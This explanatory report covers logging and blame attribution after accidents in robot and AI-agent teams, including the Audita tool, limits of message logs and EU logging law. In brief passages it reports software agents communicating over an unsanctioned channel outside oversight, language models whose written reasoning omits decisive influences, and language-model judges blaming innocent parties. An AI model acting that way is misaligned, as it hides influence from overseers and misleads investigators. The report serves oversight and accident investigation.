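The tests on blameless accidents depend less on this definition. In 300 simulated incidents, something outside the team caused the harm. The language-model judge named a culprit in every run, with all three ways of reading the log, even though its instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named anyone. A company that relied on such a judge could blame a supplier for a power cut. Du and Chen used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, as the judge, and a newer one might choose "NONE" more often. Anyone using a language model for this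 should test it on accidents that were nobody's fault.

In another test, with 74 incidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent a stop command before the worker went in. Audita blamed only the missing command. The language-model judges blamed an innocent participant in 67 to 100 percent of runs, unless the list of possible culprits in their instructions included the participant that had failed to act. Investigators who use a language model should therefore give it a list of every person and program that could have stopped the robots, including those with no entries in the log.

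Du and Chen based the types of incident on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace safety agencies. In 11 of these, someone had left out a safeguard, and in seven a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance. None involved two causes that were each enough to cause the accident alone. Du and Chen took that case, where the but-for method did worst, from legal and philosophical writing. Only one record involved an error passed down a chain of orders, though this may become more common as language models direct more robots. The results on missing stops matter most for today's accidents.

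### Forged and deleted messages

Du and Chen also tested Audita on altered logs. When they added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the log, the responsibility error rose to 0.365, and the software blamed an innocent participant in all 450 tests. With the signed log, Audita rejected the forgeries and its verdict did not change.

Signatures can't recover a deleted message, so when messages are missing, Audita reports each degree of responsibility as a range. Suppose two orders were each sufficient to cause an accident, and someone deletes one of them from the sealed log. The remaining order's author may have been one of two causes or the only one, so its degree of responsibility is between 1/2 and 1. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the correct degree was always within the range, and Audita identified each missing message's author. This works only for messages that the recorder had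 already sealed.

In tests, dishonest insiders with valid keys could make an innocent participant a genuine cause of an accident, but Audita never found that participant at fault.

### Limits of automated attribution

Audita loses its advantage when it can't replay the events. The Who&When logs don't allow a replay, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on them. This version found the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, while language-model judges found it in 41.3 to 51.1 percent, depending on how they read the log. The reduced version found the right step in 32.1 percent of cases, and the judges found it in 25.5 to 33.7 percent.

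Ordinary robot logs lack the citations, intended effects and model settings that Audita needs, and a company can't add them after an accident. Du and Chen have not tried Audita on physical robots. Their simulation can repeat every movement exactly, but replaying a real collision requires estimates, such as the grip of the floor, and the verdict would depend on those estimates.

Computing time is another limit. An analysis took 0.92 seconds with eight possible causes that affected one another, but 62.1 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubled with each additional cause, so 30 causes would take about 47 days if this continued. Investigators of a large accident would have to narrow down the possible causes first, and might leave out the right one.

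Audita also can't detect influence outside the recorded channel. In one experiment, Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination between participants off the channel, and Audita could no longer detect 15.7 percent of the responsibility. It did not assign the missing part to anyone else, but when it clears a participant, that result covers only the recorded messages.

Some mistakes don't break any rule. Suppose a robot checks an aisle as its duties require and reports it empty, but a worker is lying behind a pallet, and the wrong report leads to an accident. Software that blames every harmful mistake will blame this robot, even though it did all that the site asked of it. Du and Chen prove that no method that judges conduct only from the log can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every harmful mistake. Audita clears everyone who followed the rules, which is fair to them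 but may leave a dangerous procedure unchanged. Investigators who want to prevent the next accident still have to ask whether the rules were good enough.

The choice of rules strongly affects the result. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the facts of an accident, the finding of who was at fault changed in 69.8 percent of cases. The operator or the manufacturer would probably write the list of duties in most companies, and either could later be a party to a dispute. In the Orlando case, for example, Audita would have found no breach in the missing second check if it had used only Sky Elements' own procedures.

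Du and Chen want insurers, regulators and courts to treat the verdict as evidence, not as a division of legal liability. A verdict should therefore come with the list of duties it was based on, and someone outside the company should review that list before the robots start work. After an accident, investigators could rerun the analysis with a stricter list. If the verdict changes, the parties can argue about what the company should have required.

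## What does a log of messages leave out?

Conclusions drawn from a message log, including Audita's verdicts, cover only the network or message system that the logger records. But robots also act on what their cameras show and on how other robots move, and people talk to each other while they work. Even the recorded messages may be in a form that nobody can read, or may give a reason that isn't the real one.

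### The evidence behind a message

Robots usually report conclusions. In the swarm simulated in *Bio-Inspired Swarm Navigation on Resource-Constrained Robots for GPS-Denied Environments*, a robot broadcasts a "target discovered" message once its image-recognition network confirms a find. The log shows that the network recognised a target, but someone would have to see the image to check whether the network was right.

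Techno-Science's *This swarm of robots can clean up its own ranks* describes a method from the University of Utah in which robots share even less of what they see. Each robot watches its neighbours and estimates what the whole group is doing. The robots then exchange these estimates to reach a common decision. If they agree on something false, a log of the exchange may show how the mistake spread, but not what the first robot saw.

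A log can mislead a supervisor if it omits who made each observation. Suppose three robots report that an aisle is blocked. Each may have seen the obstacle, or two may have repeated what the first one told them. The supervisor can tell the difference only if each report identifies the robot that made the observation, as the shared map entries in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* do.

A robot may also act on incomplete information without mentioning that it is incomplete. In *Proxifield* (2026), language models control simulated drones that search for shipwrecked people. A scout drone receives a forecast of where survivors may be, summarized in blocks of five by five cells. The software leaves out every block with less than 0.5 percent of the total probability, and the scout's instructions describe these blocks as very unlikely to hold survivors but not ruled out. If the drones miss a survivor in an omitted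 block, the scout's messages may never mention that block, and investigators would need a copy of the forecast to see why.

The remedy is to store the evidence with the report, along with the version of the software that interpreted it. If 50 robots each report 20 finds an hour, with a compressed image of 100 kilobytes for each find, the images take up 2.4 gigabytes a day, compared with 120 terabytes for continuous uncompressed video from the same robots. A robot can reduce wireless traffic by keeping the image on board and sending only its fingerprint.

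A robot that overlooks a person sends no report of that person, so the log has no message to attach an image to. To investigate a missed detection, investigators depend on buffered sensor data, which someone has to save before it is overwritten.

### What happened after an order

When a robot reports that it has finished an action, its program has reached the end of that action, but the action may not have had the intended result. For example, an arm that places a box too close to the edge of a shelf can report success a second before the box falls. The supervisor may then send another robot to collect a box that isn't there.

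*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) describes robot arms that plan their work through a plain-language discussion between language models, one for each arm. The arms then carry out the planned movements without correcting them along the way. The language models work from a simplified description of the scene, so they can't recognise errors in the movement. A log of the discussion could therefore contain a sensible plan for making a sandwich but no record that an arm dropped the sandwich.

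More sensors can close part of this gap. Kacianka and colleagues suggest that their cleaning robot could log how much resistance its bumper met, since a wall gives a harder impact than a vase. They also want engineers to be able to extend the log after the robot is in use, because nobody can list every relevant event in advance. Extending the log after an accident can help investigators with the next one, but it doesn't add the missing information to the existing record.

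A camera on the wall or a person in the room can provide evidence of events that the developers did not expect. But Kacianka and colleagues point out that a witness may lie, that someone may tamper with the video, and that both might miss a light earthquake that knocked over a vase. A diving robot or a long-distance truck often has no outside observer. In a warehouse, a scale under each shelf would show when a box fell, but someone would have to buy and maintain the scales and keep their clocks synchronized with the rest of the system.

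### Coordination without messages

In May 2026, the robot maker Figure AI showed two humanoid robots tidying a bedroom and making the bed together in under two minutes. According to Figure AI's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robots exchange no messages and have no shared planner or central coordinator. Both run the same neural network, which turns camera images directly into movements. Each robot infers what the other is about to do from how it moves, and adjusts many times a second as the quilt slides and folds. If one robot pulled the other off balance, investigators would find no messages between them.

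La Nación's *Un vistazo al futuro* reports that one robot nods to cue the other to begin a joint manoeuvre. *Stufi di riordinare la stanza da letto?* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, also described nods as part of the coordination. A record of the neck motors would show the nod as a change of angle but would not mark it as a signal. The nod may also not be a signal, and the other robot may be reacting to something else. Engineers could test this by blocking the head movement and checking whether the other robot still starts on time.

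Nobody outside Figure AI has confirmed how reliably the robots do this. The company gives no error rate or number of attempts. The same information was missing from an earlier demonstration with a single robot, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

Much simpler robots can also influence each other by where they stand. In *Occlusion-Based Object Transportation Around Obstacles With a Swarm of Miniature Robots* (2026), a swarm pushes an object around obstacles while some robots act as intermediate goals for the others. In one simulated environment with two equally long routes, the swarm never completed more than 76 percent of its trials. The researchers watched the trials and noticed that the object sometimes got stuck between goal robots on opposite sides of it. An investigator who checked each robot separately might have found that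 they all followed their rules.

Robots can also leave marks for each other, as ants do with scent. In *RANT* (2026), a simulation of rainforest exploration, virtual scent marks keep robots from sampling the same places again. The marks are data in a central program that coordinates the robots, so a logger there could record which robot left each mark and when. A pallet that one robot leaves in an aisle can also make others change course, but no program records it as a mark.

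Suppose robot 12 brakes suddenly, and robot 30 swerves to avoid it and hits a shelf. In a reconstruction based only on messages, robot 30 seems to have swerved for no reason.

One remedy is for every robot to log the other robots and people it detects. If each of 50 robots tracks five neighbours ten times a second, at 40 bytes per entry, the fleet produces 100 kilobytes a second, as much as all its messages in the earlier example. This suits robots whose software keeps a list of nearby objects. A neural network like Figure's, which converts images directly into movements, may have no such list to record, so investigators would need the video from both robots.

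Designers also have reasons to reduce the number of messages, even though this leaves less in the log. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* reports that a swarm of tiny robots choosing the best area to gather in responded better to changes when they communicated less.

Programs may also communicate through channels nobody expects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated software agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Audita missed influence that passed outside the recorded channel, but a company can look for hidden channels by capturing all traffic on its network.

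### Findings made out of contact

A robot may discover something important and never deliver it. Suppose a search robot finds a gas leak at 10:05 while out of radio range and burns out at 10:30, before it can report the leak. The log at the base has no message about the leak, just as if the robot had found nothing. A supervisor may send people into the area, and an investigator may later conclude that the robot's sensors failed.

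*PRoID* (2026) simulates this problem with two to five robots that map indoor floors up to 265 metres long. The robots can sense 20 metres ahead but communicate over only 10 metres. The researchers judge each team by how much of the map has reached the base station at the end of the mission, so a room that a robot has explored but not reported does not count. This is a better measure for a supervisor than the area explored, because it covers only what the supervisor could have known. The researchers also test what happens when robots fail during the mission.

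Robots can deliver findings sooner by returning to within radio range or passing data along a chain, but both take time away from the search. A robot that is 150 metres out of range and travels at 1.5 metres a second needs 200 seconds to get back into range and return to its search. If it does this every ten minutes, it spends a third of its time reporting. Reporting less often saves time but puts more findings at risk.

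A recorder on the robot, such as the ethical black box, can preserve undelivered findings if someone recovers it, but it doesn't help the supervisor during the mission. Each finding also needs both an observation time and a delivery time. If a robot sees that a doorway is clear at 10:05 and its report arrives at 10:40, the report may look current without the observation time.

### What people tell each other

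People who work with robots settle many things by speech, radio or gesture, which a log of messages between robots leaves out. When a dozer hit an excavator at Wilpinjong, the crew's incomplete briefing and the driver's blocked radio call were both part of what happened. A worker can also wave a forklift across a robot lane without sending a message, so a robot that brakes for the forklift will seem in the log to have stopped without cause.

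A site can record its radio channels and timestamp the recordings with the same clock as the robots' messages. Investigators can then tell whether a warning came before or after an order. Speech-recognition software can speed up the search through hours of speech, but in a noisy hall it may mistake "fourteen" for "forty", so investigators should keep the audio as well as the transcript.

For the few statements that safety depends on, such as confirming that an area is clear before a truck restarts, it may be better to have the worker press a button that sends a data message. But a button doesn't let the worker say "clear, I think" or explain their doubts, as they could in conversation.

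### Can a person read the messages?

Even if the logger has captured every message, how hard they are to understand depends on how the robots communicate. The table shows invented entries for two robots deciding which of them moves a red crate.

| Kind of communication | What the log might contain | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format | Robot 7 claims task 31 | Which robot took the task, but not why |
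| Plain language | "I'll take the red crate because you can't reach it." | The decision and a stated reason |
| Learned message | 0.41, −1.87, 0.06, … | Almost nothing without further analysis |
| Watching each other | No entry | Nothing |

Fixed formats are the easiest to check, because each message has a meaning an engineer chose. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares such messages to see which ones robots need. Robots that announced only the tasks they had completed succeeded 13 percent of the time and averaged 14.67 duplicate actions per run. The success rate was 97.67 percent, with no duplicate actions, when robots announced which tasks they were claiming and releasing.

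Leaving out the release messages did not lower the success rate, although repeating the claims helped in a test with unreliable communication. A designer may therefore drop the release messages to save bandwidth. An investigator would then see when a robot claimed a task but might not see when it gave the task up, so the release messages may still be worth sending for the record.

When robots discuss a task in plain language, a supervisor can follow the discussion without a manual. Mandi and colleagues call this "high interpretability for supervision". In *RoCo*, each language model receives the task, its robot's abilities and observations, and the previous discussion. The models take turns until one proposes a plan for all the robots. Software then checks that the plan has the right format, uses only allowed actions and reachable positions, and avoids collisions. If a check fails, the models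 receive the reason and discuss the task again.

A useful log of this process has to include the rejected plans, the results of the checks and everything the models received. When sweeping cubes into a dustpan, the robots succeeded in 95 percent of runs with the full system and in none without the history of earlier rounds. In another task, removing the history improved the results. Someone who reads only the last round may therefore miss text that strongly affected the robots' decisions.

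Plain language also lets a person correct a robot. Mandi and colleagues had a real robot arm and a human partner sort blocks together in two versions of a task, with ten runs of each set-up. When the partner corrected the robot's mistakes about the scene and in its replies, the pair succeeded in nine runs of one version and eight of the other. Without corrections, they succeeded in seven and six. The main problem was the software that recognised the blocks. The partner could see both the blocks and the robot's words, but someone reading the log later has only the words, which are equally convincing whether or not a block the robot mentioned was there.

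The newer drones in *Proxifield* are divided into scouts and searchers, and only the searchers can rescue people. A scout's find is therefore useless unless a searcher receives it and acts on it. Even if the scout's message is readable, it does not show whether the searcher took it into account.

Learned messages are harder to interpret. During training, a neural network can develop its own way of passing information, because the training rewards good results rather than readable messages. Figure AI's *Helix* describes the company's 2025 system, in which two parts of a network communicate this way inside a single robot. One part interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and summarizes the result as a list of numbers. A faster part uses these numbers to control the upper body 200 times a second. A logger could store the numbers, but no manual explains what each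 one means.

Storing the movements is also easy. The faster part controls 35 joints and other degrees of freedom 200 times a second, so at four bytes per value it produces 28 kilobytes a second, or about 2.4 gigabytes a day. An investigator could use this data to see exactly how the robot moved its hand, but not whether it mistook a glass for a cup.

Engineers can train a second program to guess what the numbers represent, for example whether they contain the position of a person. If the guess is right, changing that information should also change the robot's behaviour. This takes a separate study for each network, which the engineers may have to repeat whenever the company retrains the robot.

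The receiving robot may also give messages different weights. *EgoSwarm* (2026) describes a learned policy that weighs messages from neighbouring robots by uncertainty, age and link quality. When messages were missing or late, its average success rate across three tasks fell only from 72.2 to 66.7 percent. But the same warning may change one robot's course and have almost no effect on another. The software therefore also has to log the weight the receiver gave each message, which investigators would need to find out what effect it had.

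Investigators also can't look up a rule that the robot broke. *EgoSwarm* learned much of its behaviour from demonstrations by groups of people, and its success rate without those demonstrations was 22.2 percent. The equivalent of a rule is spread across the training data and the trained network.

When one neural network controls two robots, the robots may not exchange messages, but people can still give each one a separate instruction. In the 2025 demonstration, Figure AI told one robot to hand over a bag of cookies and the other to take it and put it in a drawer. Those instructions would be useful in a log. *MA-VLA* similarly assigns each of several robot arms its own basic action, whereas most models of this type use a single instruction for the whole team. An investigator could then compare each arm's assigned action with what it did, though the assignment wouldn't explain why an arm used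 a particular grip.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

When a language model writes "I'm waiting because robot 2 is in the way", the sentence may not describe the calculation that made the robot wait. The model learned from human writing to give reasons that fit the situation. The robot might have waited because of an example in the model's instructions, and the explanation would have been just as fluent.

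Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer by adding one and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. The results show that a detailed explanation can leave out a decisive influence, but the percentages may not apply to a current robot because these were software tests on models that companies have since replaced.

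A robot's explanation can also be wrong about the robot itself. Mandi and colleagues asked language models which objects a robot could reach. The two versions of GPT-4 answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. In one example, the correct answer was "None", but GPT-3.5 replied that it could reach a yellow block. If that robot then failed to pick up the block, investigators reading its explanation would suspect the gripper, when the robot had actually misjudged its reach.

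A log of the discussion in *RoCo* may also leave out why an arm moved as it did. The last model to speak writes the plan for every arm, and a separate motion planner chooses the paths. The model that gave an arm's reasons may therefore not be the one that assigned its task, and the discussion may contain no reason for the exact path that led to a collision.

Some text that looks like an instruction may have been written after the robot moved. To train *Helix*, Figure AI recorded about 500 hours of robots under human remote control. It then used another model to generate, from video clips, the instruction that might have led to each action. This is a reasonable way to make training data, but anyone who labels accident logs this way should mark the labels as later additions. Otherwise, investigators could mistake a guess about the robot's task for an order someone gave.

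Investigators can check a stated reason by changing it in the robot's input and running the decision again. Suppose a robot reports that it avoided aisle 4 because of a spill. If it still avoids the aisle after they remove the spill from its input, the spill was not necessary for the decision. If the route changes, other parts of the input may have mattered too. In everyday supervision, it is safer to treat the stated reason as a hint about where to look, and to check the aisle before sending anyone there.

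### The cost of recording everything

Many of these remedies record more about people because they add cameras, microphones or position data. A camera on a warehouse robot also films workers who had nothing to do with an accident. Over a month, the recordings could show who works slowly, who takes long breaks and who talks to whom. Radio recordings may include private remarks. If workers expect managers to use the recordings against them, they may discuss problems on their own phones, leaving less useful evidence for investigators on the official channel.

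Bystanders have even less choice about being recorded. Driverless taxis film people in the street, and hospital robots pass patients. The conflict between privacy and accident investigation is greater still in a home, because robots that coordinate by sight leave no messages to examine. To explain an accident involving two bed-making robots, investigators might need video from inside the bedroom.

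A company can limit the harm by storing codes instead of names, blurring faces and restricting who may open the recordings. Each measure removes some evidence or slows an investigation. A blurred face no longer shows whether a worker was looking at the approaching robot. The company could keep an unblurred copy under separate control, but it would still have to protect those private images.

More data can also make the important entry harder to find. If the 50 robots log their neighbours as described above, they add 9 million entries an hour to their 180,000 messages. Suppose software searches all of them for anything unusual and wrongly flags one entry in 10,000. An investigator might then have to find a single unanswered hold among about 900 false leads for each hour of logs.

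*Proxifield* measured how too much information can affect language models. Drones that worked from a shared context scored an average of 6.0 over five runs and cost $86.90. Drones that did not communicate scored 10.8 and cost $6.20. The project's own method, based on closeness in meaning, scored 28.8 and cost $20.40. This was a test of drones at work, so it doesn't show how well people or models find facts in a log. But a company that plans to give a language model its entire log after an accident should first test whether the model finds a known fault more often with the whole log or with a selection from it.

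Any selection should leave the original log intact, so that investigators can search more widely if their first search fails. A short buffer of images and sound that the site saves only after an incident also protects privacy, because nobody can use it to review a worker's whole shift.

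## What do laws and standards require to be logged?

None of the rules described here expressly requires a company to log the messages between its robots. European Union law comes closest, but it mainly covers events inside one machine or one AI system, such as software changes and safety decisions. It covers messages between robots only if it treats the team as a single machine or system, or if a message forms part of a robot's safety decision.

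### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from January 2027, according to tekom's guide for technical writers, *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation covers warehouse robots and would usually cover driverless trucks built only for mines. It leaves drones largely to aviation law and road vehicles to vehicle law.

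Under the regulation, a machine must collect evidence whenever someone changes its software or settings, whether or not that person had permission. Manufacturers must also design the control system to log interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. This log must remain available for five years after the upload, and an accident does not extend that period. If a company installs new safety software in March 2027 and a robot injures someone in February 2032, the duty to keep the log of that upload ends a month after the accident.

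A separate rule covers machines that work with some autonomy and have "self-evolving behaviour or logic", which in practice means machine learning. If software performs a machine's safety functions, the machine must record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. If robot 0007 uses a learned program to detect people and fails to brake for a worker, the record must cover the program's decision but need not include the coordinator's order that sent the robot into the aisle. The requirement does not apply to robots whose software follows only fixed rules.

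Both logs serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation doesn't give accident investigators, insurers or injured workers a right to see them.

### Is a robot team one machine?

The Machinery Regulation also treats a group of machines as machinery if they are arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole" for the same purpose. A line of robot arms that weld a car body fits this description well. A warehouse fleet is harder to classify. Its coordinator directs every vehicle towards the same purpose, but each vehicle can also work alone, and the others carry on if one breaks down.

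If the fleet is one machine, the coordinator is part of its control system. The safety decisions that a learning machine must record could then include a message that determines whether a robot stops, such as a hold. If each robot is a separate machine, the message comes from outside the robot, and the duty covers only what the robot's own safety software did with it.

The answer also affects who has to provide the logs. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. A warehouse operator that buys robots from three makers and connects them itself could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties for the whole fleet.

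Some of the regulation's safety requirements concern links between machines, but a manufacturer can meet them without recording any messages. A stop control must also be able to stop connected machines if it would be dangerous for them to continue. Losing or regaining a network connection must not create a hazard, and machines must not start unexpectedly. A truck like the one at Goonyella, which reversed into an excavator when its connection returned, would probably not meet these requirements.

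### Supervision without a record

Where relevant, the regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine at a distance. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

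The supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. The information needed to control a machine must also not overload the operator, which rules out a screen that scrolls through every message from a large fleet.

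These rules address the problem at Docklands, where the software displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm. A drone show would come under aviation law instead. The rules do not require anyone to record which alerts the supervisor received or which commands followed. Without those records, nobody could prove after an accident that an alert appeared in time, even though the manufacturer could prove that its machine was able to raise one.

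### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has broader rules on logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help companies identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after its sale and during use.

Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results. The article has no such list for robots and does not mention messages. As with the Machinery Regulation, how the article applies depends largely on whether the whole team or each robot counts as the "system".

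Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them if necessary. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their name.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that are employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

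Because each company only has to keep the logs it controls, the record of one exchange may be split between several companies. The warehouse may hold the log of the order, and the robot maker the log of its receipt. Neither article requires the companies to use matching message numbers or compatible clocks.

### What the Omnibus changed

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the AI Act lists by their use, such as those for managing employees, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

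The final text, which the European Union published on 24 July 2026, also made a less noticed change that matters more for robots. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 are not among them. A warehouse robot that is high-risk only because it is a machine with AI in its safety system will therefore not come directly under the AI Act's logging rules, even in 2028.

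The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the Omnibus, they must reflect the AI Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, log storage by providers, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which covers companies that use the system.

This omission could matter a great deal for robot teams because the operating company often holds the coordinator's log, which may be the only record of the whole team. Unless another law requires it, the company will have no general duty to keep that log for six months. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers how manufacturers design and sell machines, so it is not an obvious place for such a duty. It does let EU countries set their own rules to protect people when companies use machines, so a country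 could try to require operators to keep logs that way.

### Which robots are high-risk?

The AI Act's logging requirements apply to a robot's software only if it counts as AI. The definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions. A coordinator that follows only fixed rules written by engineers may not meet this definition, even if it directs hundreds of vehicles.

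An AI program inside a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine requires an assessment involving an outside body. The Omnibus defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union says that programs meant only for efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function. But a program still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

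A coordinator that uses AI to decide which vehicle may enter a junction is probably a safety component if the vehicles rely on it to avoid hitting people or each other, because its failure would be dangerous. If every vehicle has a scanner that stops it in time, the manufacturer can argue that the coordinator only keeps traffic moving. VDA's warning against treating its message format as a safety standard would support that argument. The logging rules might then cover the vehicles' scanners but not the coordinator that sent the orders.

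The AI Act can also require logs when a company uses AI to manage its staff. It lists as high-risk certain AI systems that assign tasks to workers according to their behaviour or evaluate their performance. If a program that directs warehouse robots also does this for human pickers, Articles 12, 19 and 26 would probably apply to it from December 2027, and the company would have to keep logs because the program manages people. A type of system already on the market by that date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

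The AI Act amended EU aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on logging, into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in drones. The Act sets no deadline for these rules.

### Technical standards

Technical standards are normally voluntary, but companies often use them to show they have met a legal requirement. IEEE 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. A company can use it to decide how much its robot should be able to explain and to whom. The ethical black box draft suggests one way to record the data investigators need. But a company could assess each robot separately under IEEE 7001 and still have no record of how one robot's message affected another.

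A 2025 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes general requirements for logging in AI systems and a common structure for recorded events. It is meant for AI systems of every kind, so robot makers would still have to decide which orders, permissions and receipts to record.

A logging standard could still become important for robots. Once the EU recognises a standard under the AI Act, manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. The Omnibus extends this presumption to high-risk AI in machinery until the EU recognises a separate standard for machines. If the recognised standard does not cover messages between machines, manufacturers will have little legal reason to log them.

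ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the work areas where companies install them. It is a standard for preventing injuries through safe design, guards and stop functions, not for recording accidents. Driverless warehouse vehicles have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4.

### Cars and mines

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver steering. These cars must record, with a timestamp, when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

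Recording the events on this list would show some things that ordinary robot logs don't, such as whether a person had taken over. But the list covers events in one car and omits messages from other vehicles. If two robots collided because a permission arrived late, such recorders would show the collision and perhaps the braking, but not the permission.

Under Western Australia's code of practice for driverless mining equipment, companies and supervisors instead report what went wrong. Their reports can include things a machine would not record, such as a missing road sign or an incomplete briefing. But someone investigating a collision like the one with the water cart would also want the truck's orders and the other vehicle's display data. A report can include these only if the system had already stored them.

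### Who keeps the log, and who can see it?

The table compares the main EU rules. The AI Act duties in the last two rows do not apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only as machinery.

| Rule | Who is responsible, and for how long | Who may demand the record | Does it cover messages between robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, safety software and interventions | Manufacturer must build in the log; five years after upload | National authority that gives reasons | No |
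| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions of learning machines | Manufacturer must build in the recording; one year after collection | National authority that gives reasons | Only if a message is part of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider; at least six months | National authority that gives reasons | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Company using the system; at least six months | National authorities, with which the company must cooperate | Not mentioned |

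These periods are short compared with a legal dispute. If a robot injures a worker on 1 March 2029, the data on its safety decision need only be kept until 1 March 2030. If the worker sues in 2031, the company may already have deleted the data lawfully, unless someone demanded in time that it keep them.

An injured person has to rely on other laws to get the record. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court must also protect trade secrets. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products get the products' data from the company that holds it. The Act can help a warehouse get its robots' data from the manufacturer, but it doesn't give a worker access to the warehouse's own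 log.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), workers can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. An operator code such as "op-7f3a" counts as personal data if the company can link it to a person. A worker could therefore request the log entries about their own commands, but not every order the robots received that day.

Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, also limits how long a company may keep such entries. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding when to delete logs. A company that wants to keep names or images of workers for longer needs a separate justification. Storing the robots' orders and permissions separately may make it easier to delete the personal data and keep the rest.

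Message logs can also reveal business secrets, such as how many orders a warehouse handles or how a coordinator plans routes. When California's regulator publicly asked Waymo how many of its taxis had stalled, Waymo cited trade secrets. Under the Omnibus, a company being investigated by the EU's AI Office can see the case file only on terms that protect the business secrets of others, but the office may disclose whatever is necessary to prove a violation. For a robot accident, a court or regulator could similarly let an independent expert read the full log and publish only the entries that are relevant to the cause.

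### Should the law require message logs?

The main reason for a specific duty to log messages between machines is that the current rules can leave them unrecorded. Suppose a coordinator tells a vehicle to hold, but the vehicle never receives the message. The vehicle's record shows no reason to stop, and the coordinator's program may have no duty to keep a record. Both manufacturers can comply with the law even though nobody can prove that the message was lost. A company that expects a log to make it look bad also has a reason not to keep one.

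The cost of storage is a weak argument against such a duty, because the messages of the 50-robot fleet described earlier would take up only about 16 terabytes over five years. It would cost more to synchronise clocks, record receipts, protect the logs and answer requests for them. A workshop with three robots would need much of the same engineering as a warehouse with 300, so it would pay far more per robot.

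A detailed rule could also become obsolete before it takes effect. The AI Act's rules for AI in products will start to apply four years after the Act was adopted, partly because the standards were late. Figure AI has already shown robots that coordinate by watching each other. Such robots could comply with a duty to log every message without recording anything. The duty might even encourage manufacturers to replace messages with signals that are harder to record.

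Workers also have reason to worry, because a log of when each supervisor opened an alarm shows how quickly they react. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers about the system, but this does not stop a manager from using reaction times in a performance review. The AI Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, allows EU countries to adopt stronger protections for workers, so a country could restrict the logs to safety purposes.

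A narrow duty to keep logs seems justified for robot teams in which a lost, late or wrong message could injure someone. The law could require that an investigator be able to establish which orders, permissions and stop commands each robot received and when, rather than list the message types to log. Robots that coordinate without messages would instead record what each one detected. Storing the logs for a year would be reasonable, with a duty to preserve everything relevant after a serious accident.

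The Commission could include the recording part in the machinery requirements it has to write by August 2028. The duty to keep the coordinator's log would have to apply to the operating company, which would probably require a different EU law or national rules.
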